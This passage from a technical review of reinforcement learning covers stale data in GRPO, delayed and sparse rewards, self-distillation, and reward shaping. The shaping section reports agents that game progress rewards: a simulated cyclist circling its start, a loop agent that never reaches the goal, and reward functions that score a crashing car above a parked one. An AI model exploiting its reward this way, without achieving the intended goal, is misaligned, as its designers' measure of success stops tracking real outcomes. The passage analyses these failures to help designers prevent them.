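In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in the timing. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and changed only the staleness, which they held constant within each run. The model collapsed sooner when staleness was greater, after about 220 updates at a staleness of 8, about 150 at 16 and about 130 at 32. Haofeng Xu worked on both papers, so the disagreement is unlikely to reflect a difference between rival groups. The two sets of runs differed in models, training data and the definition of collapse. The Llama finding that staleness does not affect when a collapse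 happens is therefore less secure than the other Llama finding.

### Why a smaller step may only postpone the collapse

With S = 32, cutting the step size from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ moved the collapse from 32 updates to 320. The reward could keep improving until then, so an engineer who stopped the run after 300 updates might have concluded that the smaller step had solved the problem. A further cut of a fifth, to 8×10⁻⁸, did prevent the collapse during the observed period. The run was still stable after about 1,400 updates, whereas a collapse delayed only in proportion to the cut would have come at 400.

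Song and colleagues explain this with a model of drift. They used AdamW, an update rule that divides each parameter's slope by a measure of that slope's recent size, so each parameter moves by roughly the step size, η, per update, however steep its slope. In their model, staleness biases each update towards the direction in which the parameters have just moved. If the bias is weak compared with the noise, successive updates mostly cancel, but if it is strong, they reinforce each other and the parameters drift steadily in one direction. The bias grows with the average staleness, S, times the step size, so the drift starts above a certain value of S·η.

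Once the model drifts at full speed, it moves about one step size, η, per update, and more staleness can't make it go faster. It collapses when it has moved so far from its starting point that GRPO's updates no longer improve it. If that distance is R, the model reaches it after a number of updates proportional to R/η. A smaller step size then takes the model along the same path more slowly. In a stable run, the updates resemble a random walk, so the distance from the start grows as η√t after t updates. The number of updates needed to cover the same distance is then proportional to 1/η², so halving the step size makes it at least four times as large.

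The runs are consistent with this account but don't establish it. It requires the drift to keep its direction through every synchronisation, when the bias briefly falls to zero. It also requires the bias to reinforce recent changes overall, which the proof doesn't show because it limits only the size of the bias.

Training may be heading for a collapse when the slopes of successive updates become more similar in direction. Researchers measure this similarity by the cosine of the angle between the slopes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, the cosine stayed near zero in synchronous training, but at a staleness of 16 it began to rise around update 80, some 70 updates before the collapse. Song and colleagues found this signal less useful near the stability boundary, where the cosine first settled at the level of a stable run and rose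 only when the collapse was close.

### Corrections that tolerate more staleness

The limit on S·η and the 1/η collapse time apply to GRPO with its ordinary ratio and clipping, a constant step size and no other correction for staleness. They do not apply to all asynchronous training, because several methods published in 2026 train stably at a staleness that makes plain GRPO collapse.

Gradient alignment control (GAC), the method of Xu and colleagues, adjusts each update according to the cosine between the new slope and the previous one. GAC leaves the update alone while the cosine is small. If the cosine passes a lower threshold, GAC shrinks the part of the new slope that points along the previous one and keeps the rest. If the cosine passes an upper threshold, GAC skips the update. With a lower threshold of 0.1, for example, a slope whose cosine with the previous one is 0.5 would lose four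 fifths of its component in that direction. Shrinking or skipping updates in this way interrupts drift in which each update reinforces the next.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods at a staleness of 16, with synchronous training as the reference. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Synchronous GRPO | Stale GRPO | Best rival correction | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
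| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 53.7% |

GAC recovered nearly all the accuracy that staleness had cost, and it also remained stable at a staleness of 32.

Huang and colleagues trace the collapse to a different cause. They used the ratio for the whole attempt, which is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. This avoids the bias of token-by-token ratios, but small changes multiply. If each of 1,000 tokens has become half a percent more likely, the whole attempt has become about 147 times as likely, and it can outweigh everything else in the batch. The effective sample size measures how many attempts really contribute:

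effective sample size = (sum of the ratios)² / (sum of the squared ratios)

Eight attempts with equal ratios have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a ratio of 20 and the other seven have a ratio of 1, the effective sample size is 27²/407, or about 1.8. The learner then takes a full-sized step based on the equivalent of fewer than two attempts. In the runs that collapsed, the effective sample size fell before the reward did.

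The paper's method, variance controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), multiplies the step size by the square root of the effective share of the batch, relative to its value with fresh attempts. In the example, the share is 1.8 out of 8, so the step shrinks by slightly more than half. VCPO also subtracts from the rewards a reference level calculated to make the updates as steady as possible, and it caps the ratio at 8. With attempts up to 10 or 12 updates old, runs that only capped or discarded extreme ratios eventually collapsed. VCPO was stable with attempts up to 128 updates old and matched synchronous training.

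| Test | Staleness limit | Score, synchronous | Score, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The largest saving in GPU-hours (hours of use of one training processor) was by a factor of 2.5, on the AIME task, where attempts were longest and the model could call other programs. Each update took a little over half the processor time, and VCPO needed 220 updates instead of 300. Huang and colleagues kept staleness low on this task because the attempts were long and the tool output was unfamiliar. On the other tasks, the time savings had levelled off by a staleness of 10, so stability at 128 is evidence of a safety margin more than a practical gain.

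Xu and colleagues blame consecutive updates that are too similar, while Huang and colleagues blame updates dominated by a few attempts. Both explanations could be right, because the two groups started from different uses of the ratio. GAC and VCPO also both make the learner change less when its data look unreliable, so either method could work even if the explanation behind it is incomplete. Neither group tested its method against the other's.

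The number of updates is an imperfect measure of how out of date an attempt is. The machines that write attempts often run different software from the learner, so the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) narrow the clipping band only for the tenth of tokens where the probabilities differ most, and only in the direction that would increase the difference. Without this change, the test score fell from about 0.34 to 0.14 in a run where the machines received new copies of the parameters every eight updates. With this change and another that made the two sets of machines process text in the same way, the best scores were 35.8% with new copies after every update and 34.8% with new copies after every eight.

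Another remedy is to discard some of the old attempts. Discarding by age alone would leave the learner with too many easy problems, because harder problems tend to need longer attempts, which become more out of date while the model writes them. Li and colleagues discard attempts only when the queue is too long. They count staleness from waiting in full, but discount staleness from writing if the updated model still gives the text similar probabilities. Their method matched the performance of synchronous training with 47% less GPU time.

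Almost all of these results come from mathematics and similar tasks where a program can check the answer immediately. They do not show how the same corrections would perform when judging an answer takes a long time.

### Rewards that arrive several updates late

Some rewards do take time. A suite of software tests or a human reviewer may return a verdict several updates after the model wrote the attempt. The learner could wait, or it could use a quick, less accurate score and ignore the verdict when it comes. Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, proposes using the quick score at once and making up the difference later. When the slow reward arrives, the learner adds this correction to the advantage for its next update:

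correction = age weight × clipped ratio × (slow reward − quick score)

If a quick scorer gave a program 0.9 and it then fails the tests, the correction is about −0.9. The ratio adjusts for changes in the model since the attempt, as it does in GRPO. This requires a queue of attempts still waiting for their slow rewards, like the buffer that let the agents on the grid learn from late rewards. But the earlier update stays in place, so the wrong score keeps influencing the model's new attempts until the correction arrives.

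Raj proves that the corrections add up, on average, to exactly what the quick scores missed if every slow reward eventually enters with full weight. If a tenth of that weight never enters, a tenth of what they missed remains uncorrected. The proof also requires the clipped ratio to average 1 and to be independent of the scorer's error. With Raj's default setting, the ratio cannot exceed 1, so it averages 1 only if the model has not become less likely to repeat any of the actions. The result is therefore approximate in real training, and it becomes less accurate as the model changes.

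The main test used a toy problem with three situations and two actions. With two sources of slow rewards, the method reduced the error in the learned policy by a factor of 47.9. Waiting for every slow reward reduced it by a factor of 27.1 and took 26 times as long. That comparison fixed the ratio at 1, so it did not test the difficulty of a changing model. Across five versions of the toy problem, the median reduction was a factor of 21.7. Raj also checked the arithmetic on 500 prompts with real language-model scores, but has not yet trained a language model from start to finish with the method.

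## Reinforcement learning with one verdict per long task

Even a prompt and accurate verdict doesn't show the learner where a long attempt went wrong. A single pass or fail covers thousands of decisions, so the feedback is sparse even if it arrives almost immediately after the last step.

### How a final reward reaches early decisions

The simplest method credits each decision in an episode with its return, which is the sum of the rewards that followed it. Algorithms that learn from complete returns are called Monte Carlo methods. If an agent wins a game after 60 moves, such an algorithm makes all 60 more likely, including the blunders. GRPO is a Monte Carlo method, since it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. These methods can be unbiased, meaning that their mistakes cancel over many episodes, because blunders occur more often in lost games than in won ones.

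However, the mistakes cancel slowly. Suppose an episode has 100 decisions, where the better option in the first decision adds one point to the final score and each of the other 99 decisions adds or subtracts a point at random. By the standard the factory applied to its door seals, the learner needs about 1,550 episodes with each option to tell which is better. With 1,000 decisions per episode, it needs about 15,700.

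Temporal-difference learning is less noisy than Monte Carlo methods because it learns from the estimate for the next step, which already averages over many earlier episodes. But information about a reward spreads backwards slowly. In a corridor of 20 steps with a reward at the end, the first episode changes only the estimate for the last position, the second changes the last two, and so on. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate at the entrance takes just under 200 episodes to reach half its correct value, compared with seven for a Monte Carlo method with the same step size. Temporal-difference learning is also biased until the estimates are right, because it learns from estimates that are still wrong.

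An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent activity. When a signal arrives, the algorithm assigns credit in proportion to what remains of each record. The most recent activity gets the most credit, which is a mistake if the signal is late and much has happened since the activity it concerns. In *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) trained simulated networks that received a new image every 200 milliseconds and an error signal seconds later. On handwritten digits, ordinary traces worked for delays of up to two seconds, or ten images, but failed at delays of four seconds or more. On photographs, accuracy suffered at every delay they tested.

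They then linked several traces in a chain, so that the record peaks after a chosen delay instead of fading from the start. This kept accuracy on the digits high for delays of up to ten seconds. In a simple version of Space Invaders, though, it scored at best half as much as a perfect memory. The designer also has to know the delay in advance, but in a long task the decisive step may come at any time before the verdict.

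Many algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma) for every step between it and the decision. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for half its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of it. Discounting reduces noise because distant events hardly affect the estimate, but it also changes the goal. An agent with this discount prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 20,000 a thousand steps later. Raising γ to 0.9993 would preserve half the value at 1,000 steps but add noise. GRPO avoids this distortion because it gives the first token as much credit as the last.

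### How much a pass or a fail can convey

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its verdict carries on average this many bits:

−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, when the success rate is 50%. If a model nearly always fails, another failure is expected and so carries little information. GRPO can't use all of this information, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same verdict.

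| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Groups of eight with identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |

At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups contain no success and give GRPO no training signal. Larger groups help, but even with 64 attempts per group, about 53% would contain no success. At a 99% success rate, the same percentages of groups contain no failure and also give no signal, so training on verdicts is a slow way to make a good model highly reliable. Training is most informative on problems that the model solves about half the time, if the designer can find enough of them.

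### Ord's comparison with next-token prediction

Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next token of existing text, and they receive the correct token after every prediction. The philosopher Toby Ord compared pre-training with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 conveys at most about 16 bits of information. A model that has already learned how common each token is gains about 11 bits, and for most of pre-training, when the context makes the next token fairly predictable, it gains about 3.

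In reinforcement learning, attempts at hard reasoning problems ran to more than 10,000 tokens at the time, so the verdict on each attempt provided less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or two would need about a million tokens, so the verdict would provide less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concluded that the new kind of training reduces the information a model can learn from per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

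Ord cautioned that these figures are ceilings, and a model may learn less under either kind of training. Partial marks could carry more than one bit, though he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. The bits also differ in value, because a verdict is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little. To explain why reinforcement learning had recently worked so well, he offered a best guess, which he did not test, that it teaches narrow skills in depth but adds little breadth. Newer models would then show fewer abilities that nobody had trained for.

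Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is a reply to a different essay by Ord, in which he estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing during use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, objected that he had read this off a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. It added that better algorithms can change the returns a great deal, and cited a method whose scores rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. These objections are compatible with the limit on bits per verdict, but they suggest that the limit is a poor guide to how quickly a model improves, because algorithms differ so much in how well they use the same verdicts.

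A few bits of feedback may be enough for learning. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a research post by an AI company, accepts that a verdict conveys a fixed amount of information however long the attempt. But it describes reinforcement learning as a search among strategies that a pre-trained model can already produce by chance. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one strategy from a million. On this view, finding a good strategy takes most of the compute, and a model can learn the strategy quickly once another model has found it.

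### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation makes use of this difference. A student model writes its own attempt, and a stronger teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50%, the reward is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 5% and +0.18 when the teacher gives it 60%. The method sets the discount factor to zero, so the update for each token counts only that token's own reward. It can also grade an unfinished attempt, so feedback arrives sooner as well as being denser.

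Thinking Machines illustrates credit assignment with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero because the cubes melt, but the student model treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher model gave its lowest grades to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalised the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

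The post contains several estimates of the saving in computing, and each has a different baseline:

| What distillation achieved | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a model from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 | Imitating more solutions by a teacher, if these already exist | 9× |
| The same | The same, including the cost of writing the solutions | about 30× |
| 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours | 10× |
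| Copied what reinforcement learning had taught an identical model | The original reinforcement learning | 50–100× |

The 9× and 30× figures depend on an extrapolation, since nobody ran the longer imitation training. The Qwen3 developers reported the tenfold saving, which Thinking Machines set out to reproduce. In the last comparison, the student needed fewer than ten updates, against 70 for reinforcement learning, but its teacher was the model that reinforcement learning had produced, so the search for a strategy had already been done. The result is good evidence that teaching a known strategy takes little training, but it doesn't show that dense grades could have replaced the verdicts used to discover that strategy.

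Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether verdicts improve a small model more when used to train it directly or to train its teacher. The small model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the verdicts came from a fixed set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. Training the small model directly with GRPO gave 75.9% on the MATH test. Training an eight-billion-parameter teacher on the problems with GRPO, then distilling it into the small model, gave 79.3%. Distilling from the same teacher before its GRPO training gave only 71.5%, and distilling from a larger teacher, also without GRPO training, gave 72.8%. They found the same ordering with Llama models.

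A teacher's grades are a proxy for success, and their accuracy depends on how well the teacher does the task. In these experiments, the teacher became worth copying only after training on sparse verdicts.

### Learning from the error message

Often there is no better teacher, especially for a developer who is training the strongest model available. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out that a pass/fail reward discards information that the environment has already produced. A program that fails its tests usually leaves an error message. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), turns this message into a grade for every token:

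1. The model writes an attempt, y, at a problem, x.
2. A test program runs it and returns feedback, f, such as a division-by-zero error with the line number and the input that caused it.
3. The model processes the same attempt again with f added to the problem, which changes the probability it gives to each token. It writes nothing new.
4. The learner moves the model's ordinary probabilities towards these better-informed ones.

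The same model is therefore both student and teacher. The learner minimises

L = Σ KL( π(next token | x, y so far) ‖ stopgrad[ π(next token | x, f, y so far) ] )

The sum runs over the positions in the attempt, and π is the model's probability distribution over next tokens. The divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p/q) measures how far p is from q and is zero if they are the same. The stopgrad operator holds the informed distribution fixed during the update. Without it, training could also reduce L by making the model ignore the feedback.

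In one example, the task was to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that n should not be included. The informed probabilities differed from the ordinary ones mainly where the code set the end of the range. GRPO would have penalised every token of the function equally.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A random half of the tests supplied the feedback, and the full set decided the score. SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generated attempts. To separate the effects of the message and dense grading, they averaged SDPO's grades into one number per attempt. This did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO, so both the extra information and the denser grading help.

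Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn before its first success. On nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model.

The method depends on the quality of both the model and the feedback. It did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, presumably because a weak model makes little use of an error message. Vague or misleading messages can prevent learning altogether. Accuracy was 39.9% when the teacher's input contained only the test output, 42.6% when it contained only a correct solution from another of the model's attempts, and 48.3% with both. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it used the student's latest parameters after every update, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged, compared with 50.6% when the teacher stayed close to the original model.

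Solutions from other attempts are scarce on the tasks where verdicts carry the least information. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, found that SDPO performed considerably worse with only one attempt per problem, because an error message often doesn't show which decision caused the failure. They had the model explain each failure in writing and keep a list of lessons for later problems, and added both to the teacher's input. On a task that required programs in an unfamiliar language, their method solved 35.80% of the test problems, compared with 0.57% for a variant of SDPO.

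### When self-grading makes reasoning worse

In mathematics, training with a teacher that has the solution in its input can make a model less accurate. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model with SDPO and gave the teacher full solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% in relative terms, whereas GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

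They attribute the fall to a loss of expressed doubt. Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" or "maybe" before they check a step or try another approach. Without help, the model used ten such words a total of about 180 times per answer. With the full solution in its input, it used them nine times, and its answers shrank from 13,000 tokens to 1,900. A teacher that has the solution gives "wait" a low probability because it has no need to reconsider. The student learns to write just as confidently, even though it has to work without the solution.

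A simpler experiment supports the explanation. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 800 of its own correct answers. It then scored 51.0% on AIME 2024 if it had written those answers unaided, but only 20.2% if it had written them with the solution in view. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) removed expressions of doubt more directly, by instructing two models to write without them and fine-tuning the models on the results. Their scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, but the test had only 30 problems, so these falls of two and four problems are weak evidence by themselves.

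Shorter answers aren't always worse. In chemistry, SDPO took Olmo3-7B to 80% after five hours of training, while GRPO reached about 57% with answers up to 11 times as long. Hübotter and colleagues regard the missing "hmm" and "wait" as filler, and quote a GRPO answer that repeats one calculation four times. Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the range of problems. A model can do without expressions of doubt if the test questions closely resemble the training questions, but on unfamiliar problems it needs to detect when an approach is failing. The harm was smaller when they gave the teacher only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning.

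Other groups have reported related failures. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes models that began to cite a "reference solution" that was not in their input. They did so more often over 100 updates, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then declined. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the research on self-distillation in mathematics and identify collapse, a progressive narrowing of the model's reasoning, as the method's main failure. They also warn against trusting small gains or losses in scores, because one AIME problem is worth more than three percentage points and two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by 15 points.

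One remedy is to give the verdict priority over the grades. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, note that self-grading without a checker can reinforce tokens that look plausible even when the attempt as a whole is wrong. Their method keeps GRPO's reward, applies the dense grades only to attempts that passed, and phases them out towards the end of training. It did better than GRPO or self-distillation alone. Hübotter and colleagues had also tried adding the two signals. This helped their smallest model but slightly hurt the larger ones, so the best mixture seems to depend on how reliable the model's own grades are.

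### Longer tasks

Ord's comparison becomes less favourable to reinforcement learning as tasks get longer. He cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the task, each doubling halves the information a verdict provides per token.

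Success also becomes rarer as tasks get longer, unless each step becomes more reliable. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 37% of tasks with 100 steps, 0.7% of tasks with 500 and about one in 23,000 with 1,000. To complete 37% of tasks with 1,000 steps, it would need to get 99.9% of steps right. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, which is one reason why training them to reconsider less may be harmful.

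The verdict also takes longer to arrive. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asked how anyone would train a model to manage month-long projects at one bit of learning per month. A developer could run 10,000 such projects in parallel and collect up to 10,000 bits a month, but each verdict would still take a month to arrive. If the projects started on different days, the developer could update the model every day, but each verdict would then be on a project that began about 30 updates earlier. Plain GRPO has collapsed with data that stale in experiments with much shorter tasks.

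Dense self-grading is attractive here because long episodes take a lot of computing, and it lets the model learn more from each one. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a model review each completed task and write two to five points of advice, which they added to the teacher's input. The resulting agent completed 64.7% of tasks in a simulated web shop and fixed 31.2% of the software faults in a standard test set. Training took about a quarter of the computing that GRPO needed. Such methods produce one grade per token, but the grades aren't independent, because all the advice comes from the verdict, the record of the attempt and the model's existing knowledge. If the model misjudges why it failed, that mistake affects the grades throughout the episode.

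In other long tasks, self-grading has failed completely. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports on agents that work through many rounds of actions and results. With self-distillation alone, a four-billion-parameter model completed 13.3% of validation tasks after five updates, 9.8% after ten and none after 15. According to the paper, the learner pushed the model towards actions it could not have chosen without the extra information, so its choices became close to random. In *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge* (2026), an agent for airline tasks stopped using its tools after training to match a better-informed teacher. In the method that paper proposes, the final verdict alone determines whether an attempt counts as good or bad, and the teacher's grades only divide the credit or blame among its steps.

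## Intermediate rewards and the bicycle that rode in circles

Long before anyone trained language models this way, designers made feedback more frequent by rewarding an agent for progress towards the goal. Researchers call this reward shaping, a term they borrowed from psychologists, who teach an animal a difficult trick by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it. Progress is a proxy for success, and an agent can sometimes collect the reward for progress without getting any closer to the goal.

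Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a target 1,000 metres away. An untrained cyclist falls over long before it reaches the target by chance, so a reward on arrival alone would have taught it almost nothing. They therefore rewarded the cyclist for riding towards the target. In their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

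If the reward was one point for every metre gained, with no penalty for moving away, a cyclist riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres would earn about 60 points per lap. It would get about 60 metres closer to the distant target during half of each lap and lose the same distance during the other half. Riding straight to the target would earn 1,000 points once, so circling would earn more after 17 laps. An agent that discounts later rewards steeply would still do better to ride straight, because circling earns only about a third as much per metre. The circles may therefore also reflect what a beginner finds easy.

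### A small loop with numbers

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which share its title, reduce the problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the fourth. Each move forwards or backwards loses the agent 1 point, except that the move from the fourth position into the goal earns 100. An agent starting at the first position does best by riding straight to the goal, for −3 + 100 = 97 points.

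To encourage the agent, the designer adds 3 points for each of the three moves towards the fourth position. A forward move now earns 2 points, while a backward move still loses 1. Riding from the first position to the fourth and back earns 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 3 points per lap, so the agent does best if it never reaches the goal.

The designer can fix this by taking back the bonus when the agent retreats. To do so, the designer gives every position a number, called its potential and written Φ (phi). Here the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. The extra reward for a move is the change in potential, which is +3 for a forward move and −3 for a backward one. Over a full lap the changes are 3 + 3 + 3 − 3 − 3 − 3 = 0, so the agent loses 6 points per lap, as it did without the extra reward.

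| Route from the first position | Original reward | With a bonus for forward moves | With changes in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One lap, then the goal | 91 | 109 | 100 |
| Ten laps, then the goal | 37 | 136 | 46 |

The last column is always 9 points higher than the original reward, because every route starts at a potential of 0 and ends at 9. Adding the same 9 points to every route doesn't change how the routes rank.

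### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. If s is the situation before an action, s′ the situation after it and γ the discount factor, the designer may add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step, and the best policy stays the same. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Over T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

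γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

because each potential in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. The agent can't change its first situation, and the last term shrinks to nothing in a long discounted task.

The proof compares actions within a single situation. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. With the added rewards, this total becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action does not change. Klassen points out that the same identity holds for any policy. A policy that is nearly the best for the modified reward is therefore nearly the best for the original, which matters because training seldom finds the best policy.

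Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. A designer can safely multiply all rewards by a positive number, but adding anything other than a difference in potential may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such additions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the result by describing every change to the reward that does not change the best policies for a given task.

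The guarantee depends on details that are easy to overlook. If the designer leaves out γ and sets the shaping reward to Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in a discounted task, the potentials no longer cancel exactly, and an agent can gain by staying where the potential is high. An agent whose episode stops at a time limit also keeps the potential it has reached, so it may prefer being near the goal at that moment to doing something more useful. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode removes this advantage.

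### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, even a bad Φ leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but the theorem doesn't show how to find a good one. The ideal Φ is the best total reward obtainable from each situation, though a designer who knew these totals would already have solved the task. In the row of four positions, the totals are 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 at the goal, where nothing remains to be earned. With these potentials, every correct move earns 0 and every backward move earns −2, so the agent can recognise each mistake as soon as it makes it.

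In practice the designer has to guess. Klassen describes one of the original tests, a square grid where the agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner and every step costs 1 point. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential was therefore minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the steps remaining. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If n is the number of stages completed and t is an estimate of the steps the whole task needs, the potential was

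Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is on average halfway through its current stage. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The agent can't collect this reward twice for the same flag, since the description of the situation includes the flags it already has.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. For example, a goal might lie behind a long wall, with a potential based on straight-line distance. The only route first leads away from the goal, so the extra rewards penalise the agent for every correct step until it rounds the end of the wall. That route is still the best, but the agent may take longer to find it than it would without the extra rewards.

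Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why shaping can speed up learning or slow it down. A learner that starts with estimates based on Φ makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts without them and receives the shaping rewards. The rewards therefore have the same effect as an initial estimate of each situation's value. A good estimate saves time, but the learner needs extra experience to correct a bad one.

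Better algorithms can also make shaping unnecessary. Randløv and Alstrøm used separate networks for balancing and for steering towards the target. About twenty years later, Le and Chung trained a single agent to do both without shaping.

### How designers pay for progress in practice

Many designers add progress rewards that are not differences in potential, and then patch the loopholes. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that received early rewards within 200 metres of its goal. At 150 metres, for example, the reward was half of what it received for arriving. To stop the agent from collecting these rewards repeatedly, the designers gave a reward only once for each place, and only if the agent was getting closer to the goal. The paper acknowledges that an agent could still collect slightly more reward on a longer path, because it passed through more places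 that gave rewards.

In a more worrying example, Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* compares a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. If the second car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for the crash, it finishes with 3 points, while the parked car has 0. Knox and his collaborators could make this comparison for nine reward functions from published research on self-driving cars, and seven of them gave the crashing car the higher score.

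Rewarding changes in potential would correct this example. The car's potential would rise from 0 to 4 as it drove and return to 0 when the crash ended the episode. The crash would cancel the 4 points for progress and leave only the penalty of 1, so parking would be better. Yet none of the eight papers with progress rewards that Knox's group examined most closely used a recognised safe method, and only two acknowledged shaping the reward.

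Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the original reward. Knox gives the example of a reward of 10 for a successful drive, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. These numbers put the three outcomes in the right order, but a car that crashes on one drive in ten still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points per drive, so the agent prefers driving to staying parked, whatever the choice of Φ. Knox recommends writing a reward that measures only outcomes, then adding shaping as a separate term if necessary. Designers can then see when the shaped reward is rising while the true outcome is getting worse. Some researchers also phase out the shaping during training, much as Liu and colleagues phased out their dense grades for language models.

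### Moving a late reward to the steps that predicted it

A designer who can't write down a useful potential may be able to learn one from finished episodes. In *RUDDER* (2019), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues trained a network to predict an episode's final reward from the events so far. Their method, reward redistribution, gives the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in this prediction. This moves the existing reward to earlier steps without changing the total.

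Imagine a game where the only reward is 1 point for taking a treasure. The treasure is behind a locked door, and the predictions in one successful episode might look like this:

| Step | Predicted final reward after the step | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the building | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Picks up the key | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Walks round in a circle | 0.6 | 0 |
| Opens the door | 0.9 | 0.3 |
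| Takes the treasure | 1.0 | 0.1 |

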